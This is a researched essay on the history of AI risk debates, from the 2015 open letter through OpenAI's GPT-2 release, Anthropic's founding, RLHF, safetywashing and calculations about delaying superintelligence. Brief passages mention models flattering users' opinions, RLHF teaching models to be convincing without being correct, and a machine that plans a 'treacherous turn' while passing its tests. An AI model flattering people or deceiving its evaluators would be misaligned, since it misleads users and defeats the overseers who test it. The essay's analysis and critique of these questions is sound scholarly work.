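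*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, a 2015 open letter, said that AI research had so far concentrated on techniques "neutral with respect to purpose". It recommended more work on making increasingly capable systems robust and beneficial, which it summed up as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter mentioned "pitfalls" but not extinction, and did not call for any research to stop. An attached list of research topics included law, economics and computer security, so someone could sign because of concerns about self-driving cars without worrying about superintelligence.

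The letter had just over 70 signatures when it went public on 11 January, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The first signatories included Bostrom, Yudkowsky and all three founders of DeepMind. More than 8,000 people eventually signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Stephen Hawking and the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA. Yann LeCun and Oren Etzioni, who would become two of the best-known critics of the extinction warnings, also signed. The letter is therefore good evidence that the field accepted safety as a research topic, but not of how dangerous its members thought AI was.

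The organisers had several reasons for not asking for a slowdown. Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, wrote that their goal was "not to slow down AI research" but to ensure that it continued. They feared that an accident like the stock market's Flash Crash would destroy public confidence and slow the field anyway. (Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, is the institute's president.) The organisers also thought there was time. The institute's *AI FAQ* (2015) reported that most AI researchers at the conference put the odds above 50% that machines would match people at all mental tasks this century, and the institute did not claim to know whether AI would turn out more like the internet or more like nuclear technology. With decades to prepare, starting safety work early seemed to require little effort, while slowing AI seemed likely to postpone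 large benefits. There was probably a tactical reason too, since DeepMind's founders were unlikely to sign a request to slow their own company's work.

Days later, on 15 January, Musk gave $10 million for grants to carry out the research the signatories had recommended. By December, Russell and Tegmark also counted OpenAI, newly founded with a promised billion dollars, as an investment in "beneficial AI research". OpenAI later became a frontier AI company. The signatories' call to redirect research left open how much of the new effort had to go to safety, so people could answer it by building more capable AI with good intentions.

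### The sceptics: relax, Mars and the Luddite Award

Rodney Brooks, a former head of MIT's AI laboratory who co-founded the robot maker iRobot, had already advised people to "relax" in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). He accepted that recent progress was real, and that machines could now tell whether a picture showed a cat or predict from a sensor that a jet engine was about to fail. But he argued that this was only part of being intelligent, and that faster computers would not supply the rest. He also thought people were alarmed because they underestimated how far off machines with their own intentions were.

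Brooks had a fair point about how narrow the systems of 2014 were. His point about intentions repeats Samuel's answer to Wiener and overlooks the same possibility, that a machine with no will of its own can do damage by pursuing an assigned goal. Tegmark, writing in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), compared the danger to that facing an anthill when people who don't hate ants build a dam on top of it.

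In February 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the sceptics their best-remembered line. He told Splinter, in *The case against killer robots*, that he was not trying to keep AI from turning evil, just as he was not "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He thought evil AI might come in hundreds or thousands of years, too far away for him to know how to work on it productively, and he worried more about AI's effect on jobs. He argued that human-level AI needed very different methods, since translation programs had been trained on far more text than any person could read in a lifetime and still translated worse than people.

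Ng's original remark was about what is worth working on. By March 2016 he was making the stronger claim that "worrying about killer robots" was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, as reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016). Both versions hold only if the danger is remote and early work on it would be wasted. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) accepted the first point but rejected the second. It expected human-level machines later than most AI scientists did, but argued that safety would itself take several decades of research. Russell later offered a different Mars comparison, in which people plan to move there without considering what they will breathe.

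In December 2015 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, nominated "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse" for its annual Luddite Award. They beat nine other nominees with 27% of a public vote (ITIF, 2016). ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, said that doomsday talk "spooks policymakers and the public" and would erode support for research. He criticised Musk by name but conceded that Musk invested as much in AI research as almost anyone.

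Russell and Tegmark replied that by this standard Turing and Wiener were Luddites too. They added that the field had attracted more investment than ever in the two years since the debate intensified. This makes Atkinson's fear look misplaced, although funding might have grown faster without the warnings. The award also shows that the organisers did little to win over some opponents by avoiding any talk of slowing down.

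### Etzioni's poll

Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tried to settle the matter by asking experts. In March 2016 the field's main professional society, the AAAI, sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, a title it gives for long and significant contributions. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records its single question. It quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when the fellows thought "we" would achieve it. Eighty of them replied, or 41%:

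| Answer | Share | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni considered 25 years too far ahead to foresee, so he added the last two rows and concluded in *MIT Technology Review* that few experts believe AI is a threat to humanity.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell replied to Etzioni in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They mainly objected that Etzioni's survey had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell had taken the survey himself and answered "more than 25 years". Bostrom, too, thought that surveys tended to put superintelligence too early, and had written that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near. Dafoe and Russell noted that one could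 as easily have reported that 75% of the experts thought superintelligence was inevitable, and that nobody ignores climate change because its worst effects are more than 25 years away.

The answer "more than 25 years" covered a wider range of views than Dafoe and Russell mentioned. A fellow who gave superintelligence a one-in-five chance of arriving by 2041 could have chosen it, as could one who expected superintelligence in the year 2500. Etzioni told Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse*, that many would have chosen "several centuries from now" if he had offered it, but he didn't, so the poll cannot show how many.

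Dafoe and Russell countered it with an earlier survey by Bostrom and a colleague, which did ask about outcomes. Only 29 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers replied, and more than half of those gave at least a 15% chance that the effect of human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad. That could be as few as 15 people, and "bad" covers much more than extinction. Neither survey could support a confident claim about what experts believed, and later surveys asked far more people.

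Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, but he still defended the value of collecting data. He and his critics disagreed less than their headlines suggested. He told Carmichael that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" over 50 or 100 years. He argued against urgency partly by citing a contest in which his institute had offered a $50,000 prize for programs that took a science test for 13-year-olds. No program entered got more than 60% of the multiple-choice questions right. In 2019 his institute's program scored over 90% on the questions that had no diagrams.

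### Doubt as a political tool

In 2018 Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, warned that people could use doubts like these for purposes other than finding the truth. He pointed to cigarette companies, which from the 1950s responded to evidence that smoking causes cancer by promoting the idea that the science was unsettled, in order to delay regulation. Other industries later did the same over acid rain and global warming. They targeted officials and the public, since scientists were unlikely to be fooled. Baum thought the method might work even better for AI, because the experts best placed to judge the danger are often those who would build the machines, as if tobacco agronomists had been the ones studying cancer.

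Baum found only hints that this was happening. He saw no advertising campaigns, and most of the sceptics had no evident industry ties. He thought some academics might be protecting their field, where people remembered how a critical report in 1973 had led Britain to slash its AI funding. Atkinson's complaint fits that pattern, because a warning can deter funders whether or not it is true. Baum also noted that a company might instead voice concern about superintelligence to look responsible and escape regulation.

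The comparison with tobacco is limited because cigarette companies were disputing deaths that doctors had counted. In 2018 nobody had comparable data on superintelligence, so a sceptic could be honest and might be right. Baum accepted this and took no side on the danger itself. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, went further, analysing the causes of scepticism and suggesting ways to reduce it among AI researchers. Anyone who takes that approach risks explaining opponents' doubts instead of answering them. Ng worked for a company with an interest in AI's reputation, but he had also claimed that nobody could yet do productive work on safety, which researchers could check by trying to do some.

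## 2015 to 2022: safety research moves into the companies

### OpenAI's reasons for building what it feared

Around 2015, several people who feared AI decided to build it themselves, whereas Weizenbaum and Joy had thought that scientists who feared a technology should leave it alone. Shane Legg of DeepMind had told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". In May 2015, a year after Google bought DeepMind, Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email came out years later in a lawsuit.

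That December, Altman and Musk became co-chairs of OpenAI. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said that human-level AI could do enormous good or enormous damage, that nobody could predict when it would come, and that when it did, the world would need a leading research institution willing to put "a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". OpenAI would therefore be a non-profit with no need to earn a return, and would encourage its researchers to publish. The announcement did not mention beating Google.

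Publishing everything is hard to reconcile with the belief that AI is dangerous, and OpenAI's founders addressed this conflict with the word "safely" in their announcement. In the copy that Conn (2015) posted the same day in *OpenAI Announced*, they wanted AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website lacks "safely". Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, found that the 2024 version of the company's mission doesn't mention safety either, and Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, connected that deletion with OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. These changes in wording are weak evidence of how OpenAI behaves, but they do show which promises it still wants to make.

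In the charter it adopted in 2018, OpenAI said it worried that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race with no time for safety. It therefore promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

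The promise left OpenAI much discretion. OpenAI did not say who would judge a rival's values, and a company can usually find fault with a competitor's. The promise would not apply if the front-runner were careless, so OpenAI could keep racing in the situation it feared most. OpenAI restated the promise in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), but Altman (2026) left it out of *Our principles*. He wrote only that OpenAI expected periods when it would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further.

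In the same charter OpenAI said that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". The belief that AI might destroy humanity could now be a reason to work on making it more powerful. Clark (2018), then a policy specialist at OpenAI, told Congress that month that much of the organization's research aimed to push the frontiers of what AI could do.

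Moving into the companies raised the standing of safety researchers. Yudkowsky had lost status by saying he was not ready to write code, but safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind wrote code all day, on some of the largest computers in the field. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and five others at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, also helped by restating the worry as ordinary engineering. One of its examples was a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because its instructions don't rule that out. The researchers gained colleagues, salaries and a hearing, but their employers now owned the models they studied and could decide what they published.

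### GPT-2 and the charge of publicity-seeking

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared how people would use it. GPT-2 was trained on the text of 8 million web pages to predict the next word, and it could continue a prompt for a page or more. About half of its attempts on familiar topics were reasonable, though it sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed what OpenAI was withholding: the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the training data and the training code. The company released a paper and a version of the model about 8% of the size.

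OpenAI feared that people would use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It called its decision an experiment and admitted it wasn't sure the decision was right. Because other groups could reproduce the work, OpenAI hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish. It added that the techniques were so basic that nobody could control such research without slowing AI as a whole.

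François Chollet, who created a popular programming library for AI, called OpenAI's decision to withhold the large GPT-2 model fearmongering and a publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat's *AI Weekly*. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported that academics who worked on language were largely negative, and that some saw nothing special in the model. One complained, in a post reproduced in The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, that journalists had seen the large model but no researchers he knew of had. Another critic, in an essay reposted by Zeus News, thought that OpenAI achieved nothing by withholding the model, because any of dozens of laboratories might have produced the same thing within a month or two. He also thought that OpenAI had a history of using safety to win attention for immature work, but he allowed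 that its staff might have been genuinely worried when they saw the fake articles.

Other critics thought secrecy would do harm. Anima Anandkumar of Nvidia said in a live discussion with OpenAI researchers, reported by VentureBeat, that withholding the model hurt students and academics with few resources and would barely hinder malicious users. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an essay in favour of release, compared the model to Photoshop, arguing that people learned to distrust edited images because everyone knew about the software.

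OpenAI's announcement of a model too risky to release ended by inviting readers excited about cutting-edge language models to apply for a job, which helped its critics. But a company can welcome the attention a warning brings and still mean the warning. Whether the danger was real is a more useful question, and OpenAI collected some evidence on it by releasing larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

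By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, so the critics were right that others could copy it. Two other groups, however, had adopted staged release for their own models, and Connor Leahy, then a student, trained a model of the same size but said in *Addendum* that he would not release it. In one test at Cornell, 72% of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*, though a person had picked some of the samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda. But OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" in *GPT-2 1.5B release*, while acknowledging that it could not know of every threat.

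Outside reactions to the staged release of GPT-2 were mixed. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) quoted Oren Etzioni, whose institute had copied the approach. He applauded the intention but doubted that "all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark replied that the field would need examples of how to handle high-stakes research and had to create some. Altman wrote in 2026 that, in retrospect, the worry about GPT-2 was obviously misplaced.

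GPT-2's danger was overestimated, as claimed, but the claim of self-interest remains unproven, since people also raise false alarms by honest mistake. OpenAI took from the episode the policy of "iterative deployment", in which a developer releases successive models as they are built so that society can adapt. This is reasonable for dangers that appear early and do limited damage. It is also convenient for a company with products to sell, and it is a poor policy for dangers that people could not undo after a release.

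### Why Anthropic's founders left

Three of the seven people who signed the GPT-2 announcement, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Clark, left OpenAI within two years and founded Anthropic in 2021 with four others. Dario Amodei told *Fortune* in 2023 that the group had believed models would keep improving almost indefinitely as developers used more computing power, but that this would not give the models good values, so safety required something more. He said they trusted one another and wanted to work together based on those beliefs.

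Many outsiders supposed that Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI because it had taken a billion dollars from Microsoft in 2019 and begun to sell its models. Amodei denied this to the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024, pointing out that he had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself. He said the disagreement was about how to do such things and whether OpenAI's leaders could be trusted to do them well, and he thought it more productive to pursue his own vision than to argue with someone else's. This is one side's account, given after Anthropic had become OpenAI's rival.

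Anthropic's early conduct fits it fairly well. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company said that it had trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up progress. That restraint probably cost Anthropic customers, so it is better evidence of sincerity than a mission statement. It did not hold back anyone else. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic began selling Claude a few months later. (It also promised in 2023 to pause training if its safeguards fell behind.)

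The problem with the founders' reasoning is that anyone who trusts themselves more than the current leaders can use it to justify starting another company. Altman wanted someone other than Google to develop advanced AI first, and Amodei's group then wanted to do better than OpenAI. Mowshowitz's objection, that such a company induces the others to race, applies to every company started this way.

### Counting who had taken the money

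Technology companies also funded researchers who stayed at universities. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compared this funding with the tobacco industry's funding of academics. Tobacco firms had funded a great deal of respectable science, but their lawyers rejected proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous and funded work that blamed lung cancer on other things, such as keeping pet birds. Baum had used the same history to warn about manufactured doubt. The Abdallas asked how many academics were exposed to a similar influence from technology companies.

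"The Grey Hoodie Project" searched the public CVs and websites of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for ties to 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI. It coded each professor as "yes", "no" or "unknown", first for direct funding, such as a grant or award, and then for any financial tie, including a student fellowship, internship or consultancy. It counted 49 of the professors as working on AI ethics because each had published at least one paper on the subject since 2015.

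| Group and type of tie | Yes | No | Unknown | Yes, among those known | Yes, among all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All professors, direct funding | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29% |
| AI ethics, direct funding | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39% |
| All professors, any tie | 125 | 23 | 119 | 84% | 47% |
| AI ethics, any tie | 32 | 1 | 16 | 97% | 65% |

The 97% figure leaves out the third of the ethics group whose funding is unknown. If none of them had ties, the share with any tie would fall to 65%. The share of the ethics group funded directly could be anywhere from 39% to 71%. Even the low figures are substantial, but the companies do not seem to have singled out ethicists. Among professors who worked on AI of any kind, 48 of the 83 with known funding (58%) had also taken money directly, the same share as among ethicists with known funding.

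The brothers also found that 10 of 17 opinion articles in *Nature* and *Science* on AI's effects on society had at least one author with a financial tie to the companies.

None of this shows that the money changed what anyone wrote. Showing that would require comparing the conclusions of funded and unfunded researchers, as Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero did for tobacco in 1998. Among 106 review articles on passive smoking, they found that 94% of those by authors with industry ties concluded it was not harmful, compared with 13% of the rest. The Abdallas had no such comparison. They claimed that researchers who need grants will drift toward questions that funders like, without anyone intending it. They said that they could not prove the companies meant to influence academics, that four elite departments might not be typical, and that they were not questioning anyone's integrity.

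Mohamed Abdalla was a former Google intern, and about a third of the money for the institute that supported him came from industry. He would have counted as having industry ties under his own coding, a reminder that such ties do not dictate a researcher's conclusions. New Statesman reported that he had liked his team at Google and did not think the company had a malicious plan, but worried about how it made decisions.

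### Timnit Gebru and the limits of criticism from inside

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and others. The paper discussed the energy that large language models use, the prejudices they absorb from their training text, and how easily readers mistake their fluency for understanding. Google was building such models, and in late 2020 Gebru's managers told her to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it.

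Gebru replied with conditions, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper and what they had said. If Google refused, she would arrange a date to leave. Google replied that it was accepting her resignation immediately, and objected to an email in which she had criticised the company to colleagues. Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that she had submitted it without allowing the required two weeks for review. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, responded that reviewers had checked his own papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of the literature review.

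Both sides agree that Google told employees to withdraw a critical paper or remove their names. That alone shows a limit on criticism from inside the company, whether or not Gebru resigned. Dean's complaint about missing references may have been fair, but authors normally fix that by adding them. Reuters reported the same month, in a story the Abdallas cite, that Google had asked authors writing on sensitive topics to consult its policy and public relations staff, and had told some to "strike a positive tone".

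Google could not suppress the paper, which Gebru and her co-authors published in March 2021, and the row made it one of the best-known in the field. Outsiders can have some confidence in criticism from a company's researchers, since they had reasons not to write it. Outsiders can infer much less from researchers' silence, because a worried employee may have seen what happened to Gebru and kept quiet. Her case concerned present harms, but someone who thought their employer's next model might be catastrophic would face the same pressure. Several people with that worry resigned from 2024 onward.

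### Did safety research speed up AI?

Google's conduct raised the worry that companies would stifle safety research. Other critics worried about safety research that succeeded, and their main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of a model's answers, and researchers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then adjust the first model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

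In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) could teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, using about 900 human comparisons. They wanted a way to give machines goals that nobody could write down as code, the problem Bostrom had left open. But RLHF also made language models much better products. In 2022, OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI used RLHF again in ChatGPT, and investment in AI surged. Critics who feared an AI race believed alignment researchers had given the companies the technique they most needed.

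Christiano (2023) defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that any simple plan for alignment involves people judging what AI systems do, so researchers had to get the basic version working before they could study harder cases, such as tasks that people cannot judge unaided. He thought that without RLHF, companies would soon have found another way to make their models useful, and that if they had not, people would have underestimated the models for longer and then faced a more abrupt change. He did not defend all RLHF research, and warned against assuming that progress in RLHF is progress in alignment.

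Commenters on the post argued about the size of the effect. One thought it plausible that $10 billion of investment had followed from ChatGPT, and another guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion. ChatGPT would then account for 2% to 5% of the total, and RLHF deserves only part of the credit for ChatGPT. A commenter in the same discussion thought the team behind ChatGPT would probably have developed RLHF, or something equally good, anyway.

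This defence implies that Christiano's team did little good as well as little harm. If others would have invented RLHF a little later, its benefits to safety would have arrived only a little later too. For the work to have been beneficial on balance, the early start must have helped alignment researchers more than it helped the companies. The later research that he hoped for did happen, but so did the failure that Bengio and colleagues describe, in which human feedback taught models to be convincing without being correct. His point about abrupt change is harder to assess, since nobody can observe what would have happened if ChatGPT had come later.

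### Safetywashing

By 2022 people in the field were using "safetywashing" to mean presenting ordinary product or capability work as safety work to gain credit. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues looked for a way to detect it. If a model scores better on a safety test simply because it is more capable, a company can train a bigger model and advertise the result as progress on safety.

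They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions, into one measure that captured about 71% of the variation between models. Then they checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety test matched their ranking on ability. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical, and a negative correlation would mean more capable models tended to do worse on safety. The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

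| What the safety test measures | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Bias when a question is ambiguous | −37.3% |
| Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Not flattering the user's opinions | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

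About half of the safety tests closely tracked ability. One of the worst was the ethics test, which Dan Hendrycks, a co-author of the study, had helped create.

Calibration shows how a safety measure can be misleading even if no one cheats. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% sure. A common measure, the Brier score, adds the calibration error to a second quantity, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is how often the model is right at a given level of confidence. Lower scores are better. A model that is always 70% sure and right 70% of the time scores 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, while one that is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, and the second scores better only because it is more accurate. Across the language models in the study, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with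 20.1% for calibration error alone.

Ren and colleagues blame habit as well as public relations for the mislabelling of research as safety work. Readers tend to count anything from a safety team as safety research, and grant applicants describe their work in terms the funder likes. Ren and colleagues also criticise Google DeepMind for reporting a bias test as a safety result when the test scores mostly reflect a model's ability.

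A high correlation with general ability does not prove that a safety test is worthless, or that ability caused the better score. Companies that spend the most on training may also spend the most on safety, which could raise both scores together. But the study does bear on the argument over RLHF, which trains models to give answers that people prefer. Scores for such answers mostly followed general ability, so a company could not cite them as evidence of alignment. The more capable models did worse on flattery, which human approval may well encourage.

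## What a delay would cost and what it would buy

### Ten trillion lives a second

The people who joined AI companies mostly assumed that somebody would build advanced AI soon. Whether everyone would be better off waiting depends partly on arithmetic, and Bostrom (2003) did the first well-known calculation in *Astronomical Waste*. He supposed that an advanced civilisation could settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, which has roughly 10 trillion stars. If each star supported 10 billion people, every second of delay would mean more than 10 trillion fewer human lives.

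Even so, Bostrom argued against haste, because delay loses only the beginning of a very long future, whereas extinction loses all of it. Suppose the future lasts a billion years and each year is worth the same. Waiting 10 million years would lose 1% of it, and raising the chance of having any future by one percentage point would gain about as much. Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom estimated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. On these premises, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one in a billion.

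The argument depends on two demanding premises: that it is a loss when a possible person never exists, and that people count equally however far in the future they live. Bostrom thought the conclusion would still hold with some discounting of the future, but it holds only if the discount rate is very low. At 1% a year, each year of waiting takes 1% off the value of everything that follows, and the cut in risk needed to justify a year's delay rises from one in a billion to about one in a hundred.

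Waiting also leaves people exposed to other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, that advanced AI might help prevent. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent from AI could be a rational gamble for humanity. In Binder's model, the best time to launch it is when safety work reduces the AI risk, in proportional terms, no faster than the other dangers accumulate.

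Bostrom also considered people who care only about those who already exist. They can't treat a long delay as nearly harmless, because everyone now alive would die during it. They have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

### One year for the people alive now

About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. If advanced AI would prevent all those deaths from the day it arrived, and a failed launch would kill everyone, a one-year delay would lead to the deaths of 0.75% of the people now alive. With every death counted equally, the delay would be justified only if it lowered the extinction risk by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

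The exact figure is a little lower when the starting risk is high, because some of the people who die during the wait would have died in a failed launch anyway. It is 0.6 points if the starting risk is 20%, and 0.4 if it is 50%. Other assumptions matter more. Each row below changes one of them, starting from a low initial risk:

| Assumption changed | Cut in risk needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|
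| None | 0.75 |
| AI prevents only half of the deaths | 0.38 |
| AI gives those it saves 10 more years each, while extinction costs the average person 40 | 0.19 |
| The year of waiting also carries a 0.1% risk of extinction from something AI would have prevented | 0.85 |
| The delay lasts five years | 3.7 |
| All future people count, for a billion years | 0.0000001 |

Whether a delay can cut the risk by that much depends on how quickly safety work progresses. Suppose the risk is 20% today and each year of work removes a tenth of what remains. The first year cuts the risk by 2 percentage points, well above what is needed. After ten years the risk is about 7%, and another year would no longer save enough lives to make up for the deaths during that year. A person alive today would have an 86% chance of surviving both the wait and the launch, compared with 80% with an immediate launch. The best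 wait is a year or two shorter than this, because death rates rise as people age. If safety work removed only a hundredth of the risk each year, the first year would cut it by 0.2 points, too little to justify waiting.

Two people who both put the risk at 20% can disagree completely about delay if only one of them expects safety research to work. The case for a given measure also depends on how much delay it produces. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay in 2026 would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. By the same arithmetic, though, a three-day delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by 0.006 percentage points.

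### Bostrom's surgery

More than twenty years after "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, examined in detail what the timing of superintelligence would mean for people alive now. He compared developing it to a dangerous operation for a patient with a fatal heart condition. He objected to the comparison with Russian roulette because someone who declines to play goes home safe, while about 170,000 people die every day as things are.

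He began with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence permanently gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. In that case, launching increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

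The 97% figure attracts attention, but it matters little in practice because hardly anyone has to choose between now and never. A patient told that an operation kills 97% of those who have it would ask whether the surgeons were getting better. Bostrom therefore went on to calculate how long people should wait if safety work lowers the risk by a constant percentage each year. These are some of the waits he gives in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

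| Risk removed each year | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of what remains | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% of what remains | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% of what remains | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom recommends a delay of eight months, whereas the simpler sum above gave about ten years. Almost all of the difference comes from the death rate. To give people an average of 40 years to live, Bostrom assumed that everyone has a 1-in-40 (2.5%) chance of dying each year. The real figure is 0.75%, since most people are decades away from old age. His model therefore has more than three times as many people dying in the first year of a delay as really would. With a realistic death rate, his reasoning supports waiting for years in some cases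 where he recommends months.

The results also depend on values that no experiment can settle. If the starting risk is 50% and safety work removes 1% of it each year, people should launch superintelligence at once. If they care 3% less about each successive year, they should wait 29 years. If they also expect life after superintelligence to be twice as good, they should again launch at once. Most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it, which suggests that they value later years less than earlier ones. Bostrom allowed for this with a mild adjustment taken from health economics. The adjustment lowers the acceptable risk in the choice between now and never only from 97% to about 93%, because 1,400 years is such a large gain.

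Bostrom's preferred plan is to move quickly until superintelligence is nearly ready and then pause briefly before deploying it. He expects safety research to go fastest at that stage, when researchers can examine the real system and use it to help them. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70% for the first few months and 25% for the next year, then slowly after that. If that is right, a month's pause at the end is worth much more than a month now. But he assumed those rates rather than measuring them. A machine planning the treacherous turn that he described in 2014 might also pass its tests during the months when he expects researchers to learn the most about it.

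The plan also needs a developer who can stop. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company using up its lead on extra precautions, partly because such a pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. He concedes that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is only a few months.

In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom called Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerating AI and said he found this position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom had written that his analysis did not by itself support any policy and that it left out future generations. Including them, under the premises he used in 2003, would reverse most of the advice to hurry.

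Another weakness of the comparison with surgery is that a heart patient decides for himself, whereas whoever launches superintelligence decides for eight billion people. Bostrom acknowledges that their interests differ, since the old, the ill and the poor have less to lose from an early launch than the young and comfortable. His arithmetic also treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people, provided that the survivors get their 1,400 years. Few people would accept the certain death of 97% of people on those terms, which is a reason to distrust a calculation that makes the 97% risk acceptable.

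### How much risk prosperity is worth

Bostrom counted years of life, while the Stanford economist Charles Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), counted mainly what people consume. Jones imagined an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% for each year it runs but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He asked when people should switch it off.

His rule compares the gain with the expected loss. Americans behave as though a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what they consume in a year. A 1% chance of losing everything is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so they should start. As they get richer, each extra dollar matters less and staying alive matters more. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

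How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. Economists measure this curvature of utility with a number, γ. When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and well-being can grow without limit. When γ is 2 or more, even infinite wealth adds only a limited amount.

| γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
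|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

The 55 comes from the formula for the value of life, with today's consumption counted as 1. When γ is 1, the value of life is 6 plus the natural logarithm of consumption. For it to rise from 6 to 10, the logarithm must reach 4, which means consumption must be about 55 times today's. When γ is 2, the value of life is 7 times consumption, minus 1, so it reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher than today's.

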